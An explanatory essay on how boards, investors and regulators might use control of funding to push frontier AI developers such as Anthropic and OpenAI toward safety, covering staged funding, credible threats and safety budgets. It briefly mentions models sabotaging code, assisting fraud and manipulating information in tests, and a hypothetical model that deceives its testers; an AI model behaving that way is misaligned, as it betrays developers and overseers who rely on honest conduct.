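# Funding as a lever for oversight of AI developers by boards, investors and regulators

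## The money behind AI developers and the bodies that oversee them

Funding as a lever for oversight is the idea that whoever controls an AI developer's money can use that control to change how the developer handles safety. A board might refuse to pay for the next training run until the previous model has passed its tests. An investor might withhold an instalment of funding, or a government might buy from another developer.

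Funding as a lever for oversight matters most for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known companies that do little else. Google and Meta also build frontier models, but fund them with money from much older businesses.

Safety work at such a company includes testing models for misbehavior and for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone mount a cyberattack or design a biological weapon. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, models in Anthropic's controlled tests sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Security staff protect models from theft and keep experimental systems confined to the computers assigned to them.

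Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Decisions to delay or halt work may follow a written policy, which in Anthropic's case is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In November the company told investors that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of a dramatic speed-up in progress due to AI itself, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

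Safety testing and research require spending on salaries and computing time. Delaying a model's release loses the revenue it would have earned and gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. A company's funders therefore have a larger stake in delays than in any other part of safety work.

### Where the money comes from

A funder is anyone whose money a developer, an overseer or a critic depends on, including customers, lenders and employers as well as investors. Anthropic disclosed information about its funders in October 2026, when it published its prospectus, the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public.

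Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue from customers in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Most of it came from businesses that pay by use. Five customers accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September, and many customers can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. Anthropic's reliance on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, may matter more. Those marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, Financial Express reported.

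Investors buy shares, which give them a part of the company's value and sometimes a vote. Hindustan Times reports that Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, with $20 billion more to come if Anthropic meets performance targets, and that Amazon has invested about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more to come. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion and has an option to invest another $20 billion. Both accounts of Amazon's funding total $33 billion, so they may differ only in whether they count one $5 billion payment as already made. Amazon's remaining $15 billion is staged funding, which is paid in instalments that the funder can withhold if an agreed condition isn't met. Each instalment is $5 billion and depends on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity.

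Convertible notes are loans that the lender can later swap for shares. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in such notes at the end of June and could draw up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. The notes also explain the $80.7 billion net loss that the prospectus reports for the half-year. They became more valuable to their holders as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss for Anthropic. The increase made up most of a $72.4 billion charge that took no cash out of the company. Anthropic's operating loss, the loss from running the business, was $693 million.

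Some backers pay in kind, which lets them decide in advance what their money buys. A cloud company may give a developer cloud credits, which are prepaid computing time that the developer can spend only with that company. Broadcom has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent for its chips, and that the contract forbids any payment of the money in cash.

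Ordinary lenders also provide funding. Banks led by Morgan Stanley have given Anthropic a $15 billion credit line. Much larger sums reach it indirectly, through a company set up to borrow money, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion in October. Anthropic owes the lenders in these deals nothing directly.

The remaining sources of funding are donations and government contracts. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations, but at the current scale of AI development, donations matter far more to the outside groups that study developers than to the developers themselves. Governments matter as customers, and they can also make demands. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of Claude. The two sides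 are still in court.

The same names recur often in this list. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, holds its notes, rents it computers, resells its product and sells competing models. Amazon could therefore put pressure on Anthropic in several ways. But Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, so Amazon also has a great deal to lose from a quarrel.

### What the developers have in hand

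A company with large cash reserves can turn a funder away. Mint reported that by 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. After counting revenue from customers, it had used less than $10 billion of the capital raised in more than five years of building frontier models. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

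This wealth is very recent. At the end of 2025 Anthropic held $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, less than a sixth of the June figure. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that by the end of September 2026 cash had fallen to $95.6 billion but short-term investments had risen to $36.3 billion, so the total had barely changed since June.

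Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 per share on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The company expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Buyers ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. With that much demand, an investor who stayed away on safety grounds would not have left any shares unsold.

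Anthropic has large bills to set against its cash. Muppidi and Hirsch cite a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion for the computing and infrastructure contracts in the October prospectus. A week later Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion, about half of which it expects to incur before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Anthropic may not end up owing all of this, because either side can end a deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice from 2027. But it must pay for much of the rest whether or not it uses the computers.

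Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in bills due in the twelve months after September 2026, which it could pay out of savings. It can pay the later bills only if revenue keeps growing fast or funders step in again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a developer that overestimates its growth by a single year could go bankrupt. Growth has slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter but the company slipped back into an operating loss.

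OpenAI looks more dependent on its funders. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports that OpenAI recently raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that may reach $20 billion. The $11 billion roughly matches one quarter's operating loss, though some of that loss may not be cash. OpenAI has also postponed its own listing until 2027 and must raise capital privately until then.

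The 2026 figures are all less reliable than a full year's audited accounts. Anthropic's results for the nine months to September are unaudited, as Rijo notes, and the June figures are also interim. OpenAI's figures are less reliable still, because they come from unnamed people who described what the company had told its investors. OpenAI declined to comment on its revenue. Reports of its annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, range from $50 billion to $70 billion. The two companies also count revenue differently, so the $7 billion gap between their third-quarter figures is only a rough comparison.

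### The overseers

An overseer is a body meant to check a developer's safety work. The overseer closest to the developer is its board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the budget. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect a majority of the directors and have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, the corresponding body is the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt releases.

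Outside the companies, state attorneys general enforce charity law, so those of Delaware and California have a say over OpenAI, which is controlled by a charity. Regulators apply the rules legislators have written for AI or for companies in general. Auditors inspect a developer's work and report on it. Investors are primarily funders and act as overseers only when they choose to ask about safety.

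Anthropic and the OpenAI company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This allows directors to spend money on safety but doesn't specify how much.

### Four kinds of financial control

"The power of the purse" over AI developers may refer to any of four powers. To distinguish them, suppose that an invented company, Brackwater AI, has $10 billion to spend this year and a half-trained new model.

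Brackwater's board decides to give $300 million to the safety team and spend most of the rest on computing. This is budget control, the power to decide how a developer divides its own money, staff and compute. The board could also reserve 5% of all computing for safety research, which would be an earmark, or release the $4 billion for the next training run only after the current model passes a test, which would be a gated budget. None of these decisions changes how much money Brackwater has. The board does not need to threaten anyone, because it has the final say over how the company's money is spent.

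Now suppose a pension fund agrees to invest $3 billion in Brackwater over three years. Before each instalment, the fund can set a condition, such as an independent inspection of Brackwater's security. If Brackwater refuses, the fund keeps its money. The fund can't tell Brackwater how to spend the other $10 billion unless the contract allows it, and Brackwater is free to look for a less demanding investor.

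A regulator later discovers that Brackwater hid a failed test and fines it $200 million. A fine differs from withholding money because it takes money Brackwater already has, and because Brackwater cannot switch regulators without leaving the country. But a fine comes after the misconduct, so it protects the public only if Brackwater's managers expected it and thought it large enough to worry about.

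Finally, Brackwater pays an auditing firm $5 million to examine the model, a trivial sum for Brackwater that the auditor may depend on. If half of the auditor's income comes from Brackwater, the auditor's partners have next year's contract in mind while they write up this year's findings. In this case the financial pressure falls on the overseer, and the developer may be applying it.

All four differ from formal control, meaning powers that come from law or contract, such as appointing directors or halting a release. If Brackwater's shareholders vote to remove two directors, or a court orders the company to withdraw its model, the company may lose a lot of money, but nobody has used money to bring about the change. The two kinds of power overlap, since a board controls the budget only because the law gives it that authority.

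Real companies can separate money from votes almost completely. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists one share class for the LTBT and another for the founders, both with some kind of vote and neither with any claim on the company's wealth. The company's "strategic business partners" mostly hold a class with a claim on that wealth but no votes. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has invested billions and has no vote, board seat or board observer. Amazon can therefore influence Anthropic only through contracts and money.

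A contract can also both supply money and take it away, because a loan can include a higher interest rate that works much like a private fine. According to Rijo, Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% if they are issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period.

### Leverage for and against safety

Leverage is the ability to change what a developer does because it would lose money or other resources it needs if it refused. Leverage can be used for purposes other than safety. The pension fund that asks Brackwater for a security inspection has leverage, and so does a fund that wants the model on sale by Christmas.

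The published terms of the largest investments in Anthropic are, if anything, closer to those of the second fund. The conditions Rijo describes concern how many chips arrive and how much revenue Anthropic earns, though the company has blacked out the revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model for six months to test it further, it might miss a target and lose access to the money that depended on it. This could happen even if nobody at Google or Amazon wanted it to or had thought about safety.

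Funders can also use their leverage against critics. Brackwater might end its grants to a university group whose findings embarrass it, or threaten to cancel the shares of a former employee who speaks to the press. The public would then learn less about Brackwater's models, even if the company's own safety budget stayed the same.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He added that the sale had left Anthropic in "a stronger financial position" and so strengthened its resolve, Hindustan Times reported. He is probably right that another $79 billion makes it easier to refuse impatient investors, but it also makes it easier to refuse investors who want more caution.

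## When a threat to withhold money is credible

A funder that wants more caution from an AI developer can refuse to pay until it gets it. The argument that such refusals could act as a check on safety has five premises:

1. The developer needs this funder.
2. Replacing the funder would cost the developer more than doing what the funder asks.
3. The funder can tell whether the developer has done it.
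4. The funder would really withhold the money if the developer hadn't.
5. The funder wants more safety.

The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 17% chance. Frontier AI is enormously expensive and developers must get the money from somebody, but these facts alone don't establish the conclusion.

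Much of the difficulty in using funding as a lever is making the threat to withhold it credible. Such a threat is credible when the developer expects whoever makes it to carry it out, either because doing so would be in their interest when the time came or because a contract obliges them to.

### The compliance condition

In the invented example of Brackwater AI, a pension fund has agreed to invest $3 billion in the developer over three years. Before paying, the fund wants independent inspectors to examine Brackwater's security and Brackwater to fix any problems they find. Fixing everything would delay a release and cost Brackwater $0.5 billion, mostly in lost sales. Brackwater could instead do half the work and tell the fund that it had finished.

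Let p be the chance that the fund detects this breach, and q the chance that it then carries out its threat. Let L be what Brackwater loses if the fund withholds its money, and c the cost of complying. A breach costs Brackwater p × q × L on average, so it complies when

p × q × L > c

L is the replacement cost, meaning what Brackwater loses in price, delay and reputation by having to find another investor. It is not the $3 billion itself, because Brackwater can look for that money elsewhere. If the new investor pays $0.4 billion less for the same shares and the search delays the next model at a cost of $0.6 billion, L is $1 billion.

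If p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, the left side is $0.54 billion, slightly more than the $0.5 billion cost of complying, so Brackwater complies. If Brackwater thinks the fund is as likely to back down as to follow through, q falls to 0.5, the left side falls to $0.30 billion, and Brackwater doesn't comply. With p at 0.6, q must be above 0.83 for the threat to work. If other investors are eager to buy the shares, L might be only $0.1 billion. Then no values of p and q are high enough, because even certain detection and certain punishment would cost Brackwater less than complying.

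So far we have assumed that the fund never withholds money from a developer that complied. Suppose instead that the inspectors wrongly fail Brackwater one time in ten when it complies. Brackwater can then lose the money even if it complies, so the condition becomes (p − 0.1) × q × L > c. With q at 0.9, the left side drops from $0.54 billion to $0.45 billion, which is less than c, and Brackwater stops complying. Inaccurate safety tests therefore weaken a threat even when they err on the strict side.

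The condition also assumes that Brackwater's managers care only about money. Managers who also want good security for its own sake would subtract the value they place on it from c, so a much weaker threat would be enough to persuade them.

### Dependence and replacement cost

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. A party depends more on another the more it wants what the other supplies, and less the more easily it can get it elsewhere. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this idea to organisations in the 1970s in their resource dependence theory. They argued that an organisation gives way most to whoever controls a resource that it can't run without and can't easily get elsewhere.

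Weiss reaches a similar view in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law review article on the corporate structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. Weiss argues that control over cash, computing power or key staff can matter as much as board seats, and that anyone who wants to know who controls a startup should ask which backer it could least do without.

The credibility of a threat to withhold money can change within months. Weiss notes that venture capitalists gain leverage as a startup spends its cash. They presumably lose it when the startup gets more. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments grew more than sixfold in the first nine months of 2026, so an investor who might have won a concession from the company at the start of that period would have had little leverage by the end.

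A refusal can also deter other funders. Existing investors usually know more about a startup than outsiders do, so outsiders may take a refusal to invest again as a sign of trouble and offer worse terms. This could raise L well above what one investor's money is worth. But outsiders mainly worry that the business is failing. If the pension fund explains that it refused over a security inspection, they learn nothing bad about Brackwater's sales, and some may see an opportunity to invest.

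Nobody has measured how much any of this matters for frontier developers. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* (2024), a post from a training programme for AI safety researchers, calls the extent of investors' power unclear. Its author points out that investors regularly fail to stop companies from making ruinous decisions, as happened with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and expects their power to vary with the company, the decision and the timescale. One commenter replied that OpenAI also has to consider future investors, who will look at how it treated earlier ones before deciding what a stake is worth. That seems right, but it gives OpenAI a reason to please investors in general, whatever they want.

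By late 2026 OpenAI needed outside money to cover its losses, but it could replace any one investor in a large funding round much more easily than it could do without the round. An investor who sells existing shares puts even less pressure on a developer, because someone else buys them and the developer has the same amount of cash as before.

Companies that supply computing power are harder to replace. Weiss observes that large technology companies can offer AI startups both money and computing power. A developer that fell out with its main cloud company would have to find spare chips elsewhere and move its work onto them, and might have to postpone a model. For a frontier developer, these companies probably come closest to satisfying the first two premises.

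### Staged funding

A funder that pays in instalments can review what a developer is doing before each payment and decide whether to stop. This is standard in venture capital, which funds young companies that may fail or grow very large. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* defines staged financing as investing only enough for the company to reach the next milestone in its business plan. Sahlman (1990), drawing on trade data and fieldwork in *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations*, called staging "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist".

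Staging helps most when an investor can't easily see what managers are doing with the money. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, predicted that investors would check more often where managers could more easily misuse funds unnoticed. In a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies, he found more frequent monitoring in industries with fewer physical assets and more spending on research, and in those where companies' market value was high relative to the accounting value of their assets. Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that investors located farther from a company used more rounds, with less money in each and less time between them. Investors who can't watch a company closely seem to compensate by giving it less money at a time.

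Frontier AI developers partly fit this pattern because they spend heavily on research and their valuations depend on future growth. But venture capitalists use staging to find out whether a business is wasting money or failing, and while they can learn much of that from its accounts, they can't learn from them whether a model would help someone design a biological weapon. Weiss notes that investors tend to know less about the product than the entrepreneurs do. A funder that wanted a high p on a safety condition would have to hire people who could test models, and the developer would have to give them access.

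Whether a threat is credible also depends on the contract. Some contracts set milestones in advance, such as a sales target or a stage of product development, and the investor pays as the company reaches them. An investor who agreed to sales milestones can't add a safety test halfway through. Under other contracts, the two sides negotiate each round separately, so the investor can add new conditions, such as a safety test, but can also excuse a company that fails to meet them. Amazon's remaining instalments for Anthropic depend on computing capacity, so a failed safety test wouldn't by itself stop a payment.

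*Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* treats the threat to walk away as an important but incomplete explanation for funding startups in stages. It draws on the history of GO Corporation, a startup that Jerry Kaplan built with the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, to argue that staging also helps founders and investors work as a team when each side depends on the other's effort. A safety milestone might help an AI developer and its investors in a similar way, because they would have to agree before training began on what would count as passing.

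### The soft budget constraint

Withholding money from a company usually hurts its owners. Suppose the pension fund holds a tenth of Brackwater's shares. If it carries out its threat and Brackwater loses $1 billion, the fund's stake falls by roughly $100 million. If it holds 40%, it loses roughly $400 million. So the large L that makes a threat frightening tends to come with a low q, at least when the funder is a big shareholder.

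Economists call the broader problem the soft budget constraint. János Kornai introduced the term to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could overspend because the government would cover their losses. Economists have since applied it to market economies. In *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) proposed a clearer definition and compared the theory with work on other commitment problems. In all of these problems, someone makes a threat or promise that they later won't want to keep.

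Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin published an influential model of the problem in 1995. In a simple example, a bank lends $100 million for a factory, and the manager lets costs run so high that it needs another $50 million before it can open. The finished factory will repay the bank $80 million, while the half-built one is worth $10 million as scrap. The bank would not have agreed at the start to lend $150 million to get back $80 million. But the first $100 million is already spent, and another $50 million now raises what the bank gets back from $10 million to $80 million, so it lends the money. A manager who expects this has little reason to control costs, even if the bank warned against overspending.

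A half-trained model is like the half-built factory. If the pension fund discovers Brackwater's breach after most of the training is done, stopping would waste most of what the fund has paid for. Suppliers also have future sales to protect, such as the computing Amazon expects to sell to Anthropic.

New investors can withhold money without damaging an investment of their own, because they haven't made one yet. Their threats are most credible before the first payment, so a funder that cares about safety should ask for what it wants then. Customers who own no shares have no investment to damage either, but if they stop buying, they may lose a product their work depends on.

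### Evidence from conditional aid

Foreign aid provides much evidence on what happens when funders attach conditions to money. From the 1980s, donors lent to poor countries through structural adjustment programmes, which required governments to reform their economic policies. Many of these governments depended heavily on the money. Villanger (2003) cites five studies that found such conditions fail, and asks why a government that needs aid so badly doesn't do what the donor wants.

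In *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, Svensson (2006) describes his earlier analysis of 200 structural adjustment programmes. He found no correlation between the share of the promised money that donors paid out during the reform period and whether the government had carried out the reforms. Governments that broke their promises to reform were apparently no more likely to lose the money than those that kept them. Svensson calls this evidence preliminary, and donors may have had good reasons to excuse some governments, such as economic shocks that made reform harder. Even so, governments had little reason to take the threat to withhold aid seriously.

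Svensson blames the way donor agencies budget. An agency typically commits money to a country first and decides later whether to pay it out. By then it usually has no other use for the money, and its funders may respond to an unspent balance by cutting next year's budget. Many country departments at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, made as much as 40% of their payments for the year in the last two months of the budget cycle. Only 2% of the people interviewed there said promotions depended on how well someone's past projects had performed.

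Donors were also bad at detecting breaches. In the early 1990s they paid for most of a Ugandan government grant to primary schools, and the World Bank, working from central government accounts, thought the programme was going well. A survey of 250 schools found that only 13% of the money had reached them between 1991 and 1995. Local officials and politicians had taken most of the rest. The government then began announcing each payment in the newspapers, so that head teachers and parents could complain if their school's money didn't arrive. By 2001 schools were receiving 80% of what the government owed them, and Svensson credits the newspaper campaign with a significant part of the improvement. Just as parents and teachers were much better placed than donors to notice missing money, employees and outside testers at an AI developer might be better placed than investors to notice a skipped test.

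Publicity can also make a funder more willing to stop paying. A survey in Tanzania found that only about 20% of the money in a school-book programme had reached schools. After the Norwegian press reported this, Norway's auditor general investigated whether the Norwegian embassy should have kept paying.

A funder can detect every breach and still get little for its money if the condition is easy to satisfy on paper. According to a World Bank study that Svensson cites, governments that had to write a poverty reduction strategy to qualify for support put more effort into completing the document than into improving how they made policy. If an investor required an AI developer to publish a safety policy, the developer could respond in the same way.

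Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments’ Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, agrees that conditions don't produce lasting reform in an unwilling country, but argues that aid has improved policy choices overall. His view is compatible with Svensson's result. A government that half wants a reform has a low c, so a doubtful threat or some help with the cost may be enough to persuade it. If AI developers behave similarly, funders will have more influence over companies that already lean towards caution than over those that most need a check.

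The aid evidence applies most directly to funders with a fixed budget to use up, such as government agencies and some foundations. An investor that withholds $1 billion from Brackwater can invest it in something else, so it doesn't face the pressure to spend that Svensson describes. But it does have the value of its shares to protect.

### Making threats more credible

A funder can raise q by giving up its discretion. The pension fund could put its $3 billion in an account that a third party controls, with instructions to pay each instalment only after independent inspectors certify Brackwater's security. Nobody at the fund would then have to decide to punish Brackwater. If q rose from 0.5 to 1, the expected cost of a breach would double from $0.30 billion to $0.60 billion, and Brackwater would comply.

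Automatic instalments have several drawbacks. The fund would give up whatever it could have earned on the money elsewhere, perhaps $150 million a year at a 5% return. It would also have to say in advance exactly what counts as passing, and a test written in January may miss a dangerous ability that appears in June. Brackwater would probably demand a higher price for its shares to cover the risk that the inspectors fail it by mistake. Stopping the payments would hurt both sides, so they would be tempted to rewrite the contract after a failed inspection, and the arrangement therefore depends on the third party's power to refuse.

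Another option is to charge for a breach instead of withholding money. The higher interest on any notes that Anthropic issues to Broadcom in a Breach Period is one such charge. A lender gains from enforcing such a clause, so it has less reason to ignore a breach. But an extra four percentage points on $1 billion of notes is only $40 million a year, so a developer that would lose $0.5 billion by complying with a safety condition would pay the interest and stay in breach.

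Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work*, proposed that donors commit a single sum to a group of countries, instead of a separate sum to each, and divide it according to their relative performance. Money withheld from one government would go to another, so the donor could punish poor performance without leaving its budget unspent. Comparing governments also makes their effort easier to judge, since a shock that hits the whole group doesn't make any one of them look worse than the others.

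A government that gave grants of computing time to several AI developers could try the same thing. Unless it also set a minimum standard, it would have to give out the whole amount even if every developer had performed badly. Developers couldn't plan around a particular amount, and each would gain if its rivals looked careless. The grants would also have to be large enough to matter, which is difficult with a company as rich as Anthropic.

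Joint action by funders changes L instead. If every investor that Brackwater might turn to asked for the same inspection, Brackwater could no longer avoid it by finding another investor. But each investor would be tempted to drop the demand, and the more investors refused to fund Brackwater without an inspection, the better the terms it would offer to one that didn't. In Anthropic's IPO, the investors behind about 85% of the orders would have had to stay away before any shares went unsold. Competition authorities might also object to investors agreeing on the terms they will accept.

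Aid donors have found it hard to coordinate even though they largely share a goal. The typical recipient country had 23 official donors in 2000, and Tanzania's government had to write about 2,000 reports for donors and receive more than 1,000 delegations every year. Donors had long known about the problem but did little about it until they signed declarations in 2003 and 2005. Svensson infers that coordination may have very large drawbacks, including political ones for each donor.

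A single dominant funder would avoid those problems, and Svensson mentions the Marshall Plan, with its one donor, as a possible example. But a dominant investor in an AI developer would have the most to lose from cutting it off. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, lenders too small to pay for a rescue alone are less likely to rescue a bad project. Spreading a developer's funding among many small investors might therefore make each investor more willing to refuse further funding, but make a joint refusal harder to coordinate.

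### What the funder wants

The condition p × q × L > c also applies to an investor who will pay only if Brackwater skips the inspection and releases its model early. Weiss warns that investors could use staged funding this way, and gives an example in which an investor succeeds against a board that wants only what is best for society. The large technology companies that hold the most leverage over AI startups may want early access to the startups' technology or more sales of cloud computing. Automatic instalments and joint action would strengthen those demands as much as demands for safety.

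Commercial conditions also tend to be easier to enforce. An investor can see whether a product is on sale, so p is close to 1. It also has a financial reason to insist, which raises q. Releasing a model early brings in revenue, so c may be small or even negative. Suppose rival investors are eager to invest and L is only $0.1 billion, which was far too little to get Brackwater to fix its security. With p at 1 and q at 0.9, the threat is worth $0.09 billion. If releasing the model a month early would cost Brackwater a net $0.05 billion, Brackwater will release it early.

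## Budgets set aside for safety work

Managers at an AI developer who dislike an investor's conditions can look for another investor, but they can't do the same with their board. When a board attaches safety conditions to its own company's budget, its leverage therefore doesn't depend on how hard it would be to replace. The board still has to find out whether managers have met the conditions, and to follow through if they haven't. It may also have less control than it appears to, because boards usually approve broad totals and leave executives to divide up the staff and chips, so the people a board wants to check often make the important decisions.

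Suppose Brackwater AI, a hypothetical developer with a $300 million earmark for its safety team and a $4 billion budget for its next training run, discovers that its current model deceives testers. If the board responds by cutting the earmark, it punishes the people who found the problem, while the managers who want the next model lose nothing and may gain the safety team's chips. If the board instead makes the $4 billion a gated budget, those managers can't train their model until somebody fixes the deception, which gives them a reason to lend the safety team engineers and chips.

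Brackwater still needs a budget set aside for safety work, because without safety staff and compute nobody could run the test or work on a fix. But such a budget gives the board no leverage, since a board that cares about safety would never want to carry out a threat to withdraw it.

One drawback of gates is that managers may pressure the testers, because with $4 billion waiting, they gain as much from an easier test as from a safer model. However, a board can enforce a gate at less expense than an investor can withhold money, because Brackwater can use its rented chips to serve customers or do safety research in the meantime. It has to pay for the chips whether or not it trains a model on them.

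### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment, led it. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both its leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount in the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

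According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On any of these readings, the promised compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows, because "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

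To see how much it shrinks, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023 and its capacity then doubled annually.

| Year | Total capacity | 20% every year | 5% every year | Mostly in year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 800 | 20 | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 1,500 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of total | | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

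Even on the most generous interpretation, safety research gets 80 of 1,500 units, or 5.3%, and only 2.5% of capacity in the last year. These growth rates are invented, but if any fast-growing company promises a share of its current capacity, that amount will be a small share of its later capacity.

In 2026, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team had received only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. In the table's first year, a team on 1% would be far behind schedule if OpenAI meant 20 units a year, but exactly on schedule if it meant to deliver most of the compute in year four. The promise is so vague that it is very hard to break, and therefore nearly useless to anyone who wants to hold the company to it.

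In its defence, OpenAI may have spent more compute on aligning superintelligence than Kahn's sources knew. They described what one team received, but OpenAI had dedicated the compute to the problem as a whole and said at the time that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, did reply publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and put more emphasis on testing current models than on theoretical work about future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they didn't address the 20%.

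The team seems to have depended heavily on Sutskever. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute then got worse, because nobody left on the team had the standing to argue for its share. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. On either account, the team had to bargain every quarter for compute that OpenAI had already publicly promised.

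### One third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 *Science* paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and related problems. Unlike under OpenAI's pledge, the amount set aside would grow with the company. If research took up half of the 1,500 units in the table, a third of it would be 250 units, about three times the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge.

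The main argument for setting aside a large fixed share of the budget for safety is that a developer left to itself will probably spend too little. It pays for all of its safety research, but rivals and the public get much of the benefit. If every developer had to spend a third of its budget this way, none would fall behind its rivals by doing so.

The specific figure of one third is much harder to defend. Nobody has shown that a third is better than a tenth or a half, and a company may not have enough good researchers and ideas to use the money well. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which speeds up the race it was meant to make safer. A developer that spends a third of a rapidly growing budget on safety can still increase its spending on more powerful models every year.

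The effect of a larger safety share also depends on where the compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI models more powerful. In this model, taking the extra safety compute from customers' share does not change when new capabilities arrive. If the developer takes it from capability research instead, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays the benefits to customers.

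In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk at full speed is assumed to be lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. They aren't forecasts, because the 75% and 25% are assumptions. But they suggest that setting aside compute for safety could help a good deal without slowing frontier development, if safety research works roughly as the model assumes.

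Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities. That exception is important because developers do much of their safety work on the same models they are trying to improve.

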